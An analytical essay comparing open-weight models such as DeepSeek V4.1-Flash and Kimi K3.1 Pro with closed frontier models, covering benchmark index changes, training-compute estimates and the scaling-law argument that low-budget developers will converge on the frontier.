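Differences in score depend heavily on the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4-Pro 52 points in April and the leader, GPT-5.5, 60. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points, comparable to GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 had therefore caught up with a model that was at least eleven weeks old. Artificial Analysis also changed the tests, which lowered V4-Pro's score to 44 by July and K3's to 44 by October.

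Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was scored both before and after the October change to the index, which allows an unusually clean comparison. It came out on 23 October and scored 55, fourth overall and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46, 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and its gap to the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12.

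The table gives scores from version 5. The DeepSeek model is an October update of V4.1-Flash.

| Test | Best closed model | K3.1 Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 58 | 46 | 32 |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 72% | 45% | – |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 68% | 37% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 63% | 34% | 13% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 46% | at most 28% | 28% |

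Some of the widening comes from how Artificial Analysis chose and scored the questions. For the physics test, it dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, the leader is 27 percentage points ahead of K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro could also solve the 30 dropped questions, the lead on the full set would be 15 points. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science also give no credit for work that fails an essential check, even if it is nearly correct.

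Both sets of questions are legitimate. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark reflects the time when it was made, so no single set can measure the gap fairly over several years. An old test understates the gap once the best models get nearly everything right, while a new one may contain few questions that a weaker model can answer.

### Uneven strengths

K3.1 Pro is better than the leading models at some tasks and far behind them at others. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents in a command-line terminal, and led Artificial Analysis's ranking on that test. K3 had scored 13%. According to a post on Moonshot's Kimi blog, the two share a base model, and the difference is K3.1 Pro's "substantially larger post-training compute". Moonshot used the extra compute for reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas.

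| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks | 56% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics, earlier version) | 23% | 25% |

A rise of 54 points on one coding test and 5 on another suggests that some of the improvement was specific to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and tasks like it. Results on FrontierCode, whose questions are private, also suggest this. The best open-weight score there was V4.1-Flash's 28%, so K3.1 Pro can't have scored higher, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. K3.1 Pro also scored 30 points below GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, according to Moonshot's own figures.

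Private tests don't always show a large gap, however. AA-Briefcase tests models on long office tasks using fully private data and ranks them by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second with 1543, behind Fable 5 with 1574. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win only about 54% of comparisons with K3. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

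The gap between publicity and results on new tests is bigger for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek released it in September 2026 with 552 billion parameters and off-peak prices as low as $0.60 per million output tokens. The headline of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) described its benchmarks as "eclipsing" those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On version 5 of the index, the model's October update scored 32, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest line of models. Still, on an index of computer-security tests it scored 57%, compared with 41% for K3, which has five times as many parameters.

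Lower-spending developers also don't always offer the lowest price per task. On version 5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Opus 5.5 at $1.27 per task, an eighth of the price. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the Kimi model's cost at $2.11 per task on the previous version. The two versions have different tasks, so the $1.27 and $2.11 prices are only roughly comparable.

### How much compute these models took

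V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times V3's. K3's training compute is harder to estimate because at launch Moonshot gave its total size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but not its active parameters or training data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put the active parameters at about 50 billion, which matches the total multiplied by the share of experts in use (16 of 896). After Moonshot released the weights, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) put them at 104 billion. The share of active experts understates the share of active parameters because some parts of a mixture-of-experts model process every token.

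If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as V4-Pro's. If it used 33 trillion tokens, pretraining took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, pretraining would have cost between $16 million and $33 million, excluding the post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
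|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | Published parameters, assumed tokens |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶, often far less | Statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish |
| GPT-4.5 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | Hugging Face's cost estimate, converted |

V4-Pro may therefore have taken about a tenth of the compute of a large Claude model and a twentieth of GPT-4.5's. That is low by the leaders' standards, but more than 200,000 times what Karpathy used to beat GPT-2. Moonshot also emphasizes scale rather than thrift in presenting K3. In the launch post on its Kimi blog, it describes a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and says that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. But it also credits better designs, data and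 training methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

Using a tenth of the compute sets a developer back by about seven or eight months of frontier progress, judging by the Llama models and GPT-4.5. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to be three to six months behind. If the compute estimates are right, they have made up for some of the difference in compute with good methods, longer post-training or training on answers from stronger models. It is also possible that the Claude models closest to theirs in capability took much less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make the difference in compute smaller.

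Chinese developers are at a much greater disadvantage in total computing capacity than in the size of a single training run. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the largest US data centre. This comparison covers only two sites rather than each country's total capacity, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is known to have trained its models at Horinger. But it helps explain why a shortage of chips hasn't stopped these companies from training large models. Ten thousand H100s could pretrain V4-Pro in about a month. A developer with few chips has enough computing power for that run, but can't also run many large experiments and serve millions of customers. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has published its total R&D compute spending, so nobody can say how much less they spend than the leaders overall.

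### The argument that the gap must close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the frontier, even if the leaders keep raising their spending. By a "meek" model they mean one from a developer whose budget is small and stays the same. Their argument starts from a scaling law for a developer that divides its compute well between model size and data:

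**L(C) = A × C^−α + L₀**

L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A × C^−α is the part that shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues set A at 1,070, α at 0.155 and L₀ at 1.7. C is *effective* compute, which treats better methods as if they were extra FLOP. It grows for three reasons:

- Hardware improves, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year (g_h).
- Methods improve, so a FLOP achieves 2.8 times as much each year (g_a).
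- The leader spends 3.57 times as much each year (g_i). The meek developer's spending doesn't change.

If both developers start with the same compute, C₀, the leader's advantage in loss after t years is

**ΔL(t) = A × [(g_h × g_a)^t × C₀]^−α − A × [(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C₀]^−α**

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them must eventually do the same. At first it grows, because the leader's loss falls faster. It peaks at

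**t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_a)] ÷ (α × ln g_i)**

which comes to 3.3 years with these values. In the invented case below, two developers each begin with a $16 million run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of them never spends more than that.

| Years later | Leader's spending on a run | Meek developer's loss above L₀ | Leader's loss above L₀ | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 million | 0.1427 | 0.1427 | 0 |
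| 1 | $57 million | 0.1155 | 0.0948 | 0.0207 |
| 3 | $729 million | 0.0756 | 0.0418 | 0.0338 |
| 5 | $9.3 billion | 0.0495 | 0.0185 | 0.0310 |
| 10 | $5.4 trillion | 0.0172 | 0.0024 | 0.0148 |

After ten years, the leader is spending $5.4 trillion, and its advantage is less than half as large as it was in year three. No company could spend that much. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the loss gap would hardly change if spending stopped growing after five years.

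Measured in time, however, the meek developer falls further behind, as any developer on a fixed budget does while the leader's spending grows. It matches the leader's year-three model 2.8 years late and the year-ten model 9.3 years late. People could therefore disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, depending on whether they measure it in months or in loss.

Gundlach and colleagues also consider people who only use models. Under their assumptions, a fixed budget per token buys the use of a model nine times larger each year, and a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times more training compute. Users with little money should therefore catch up much faster than developers with little money. This argument covers only the cost of use, because someone else still has to train the large model.

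### Why a small difference in loss can matter

People may still notice the difference between two models as the loss gap shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5% chance of error, the answer is 2.65 ÷ ΔL tokens, where ΔL is the loss gap. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on their work, concludes that users will find it increasingly hard to tell the models apart. In the invented case, the number of tokens rises from 78 in year three to 179 in year ten, but 179 tokens is about a paragraph. Real users are much worse at this than an ideal observer, but a gap that an ideal observer can detect within a paragraph is not negligible.

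The more serious objection is that small errors accumulate over long tasks. Three of the people who made the original argument helped develop this objection in a later paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that convergence depends on whether the measure of performance has a ceiling. If it does, as with a benchmark that stops at 100%, both developers approach the ceiling and the gap closes. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate.

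The length of task that a model can complete has no ceiling. If a task has n steps and a model fails each step independently with probability ε, the longest task it can finish with probability q is

**n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q ÷ ε**

Halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.5% right has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task.

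Suppose errors per step in the invented case are proportional to the loss above L₀. After three years, the leader's model could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the meek developer's could. The ratio would rise to 2.7 after five years and 7.2 after ten, even though the leader's advantage in loss shrinks for most of that time. The assumption that errors are independent is too simple, but these opposite trends don't depend on the exact numbers.

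Fogelson and colleagues think different users need different measures. In their example, a software engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct will see less and less difference between cheap and expensive models. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task will keep finding the expensive model more useful. In chess, any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though it would still matter in a match against another program.

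They also answer several other objections:

- Leaders may keep their best methods secret. This would slow the meek developer, but on a measure with a ceiling it would still catch up, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely.
- Some improvements work better in large runs. This is equivalent to faster growth in the leader's spending, so convergence takes longer but still happens.
- Sometimes only rank matters, as when a contract goes to the best model. Here they concede the point, because the leader can keep winning with a tiny advantage.

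The argument assumes that models get steadily better at predicting a fixed body of human text, so reinforcement learning and synthetic data are harder to fit into it. A model that learns from its own attempts can acquire skills that aren't in the text, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion holds in that case.

Leaders also have models that they haven't released. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's loss curve included three generations of powerful internal models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a follower that trails released models by 93 days is about nine months behind. A fixed head start wouldn't stop the follower from catching up on a measure with a ceiling, but it would matter a lot if the leader used the unreleased model to speed up its own research.

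### What has happened since

Some evidence since July 2025 fits the convergence argument. K3.1 Pro came within three points of the leader on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning when given enough thinking time.

Other evidence fits the objections better. When Artificial Analysis replaced the tests, the gap grew from 3 points to 12. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it at about 11 to 12 points in December, a month after Moonshot released the weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). This pattern may continue, with cheaper models catching up on each set of tests until people write a harder one. A steady lag in months also means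 a growing difference in ability if progress at the frontier speeds up, as Epoch AI found it did after April 2024.

None of these models tests the theory well, because DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't "meek" in Gundlach and colleagues' sense of having a fixed budget. DeepSeek's pretraining compute grew about 2.2-fold a year in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost of a run rose about 1.6-fold a year. Moonshot went from 1 trillion parameters in K2 to 2.8 trillion in K3. Both developers have stayed a few months behind the leaders, but they did so while increasing the size of their runs and learning from the leaders, so their record doesn't show that a developer with a fixed budget would have kept up.

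The original paper's data on smaller budgets are mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best had moved much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro. When Gundlach and colleagues instead compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called these data inconclusive.

A better test is what an old frontier budget buys now. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that the leaders' advantage over a developer with that budget peaked in the early to mid-2020s. In 2026 the same money would rent more than enough chips to train Puro-2B, which solves 60% of a set of school mathematics problems. Puro-2B is far better than GPT-2, and the difference in loss between it and the best models may well be shrinking. But the best models now solve most of a set of research-level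 physics problems, so a developer on GPT-2's budget is still far behind the frontier in what its model can do, even after seven years of shared progress.
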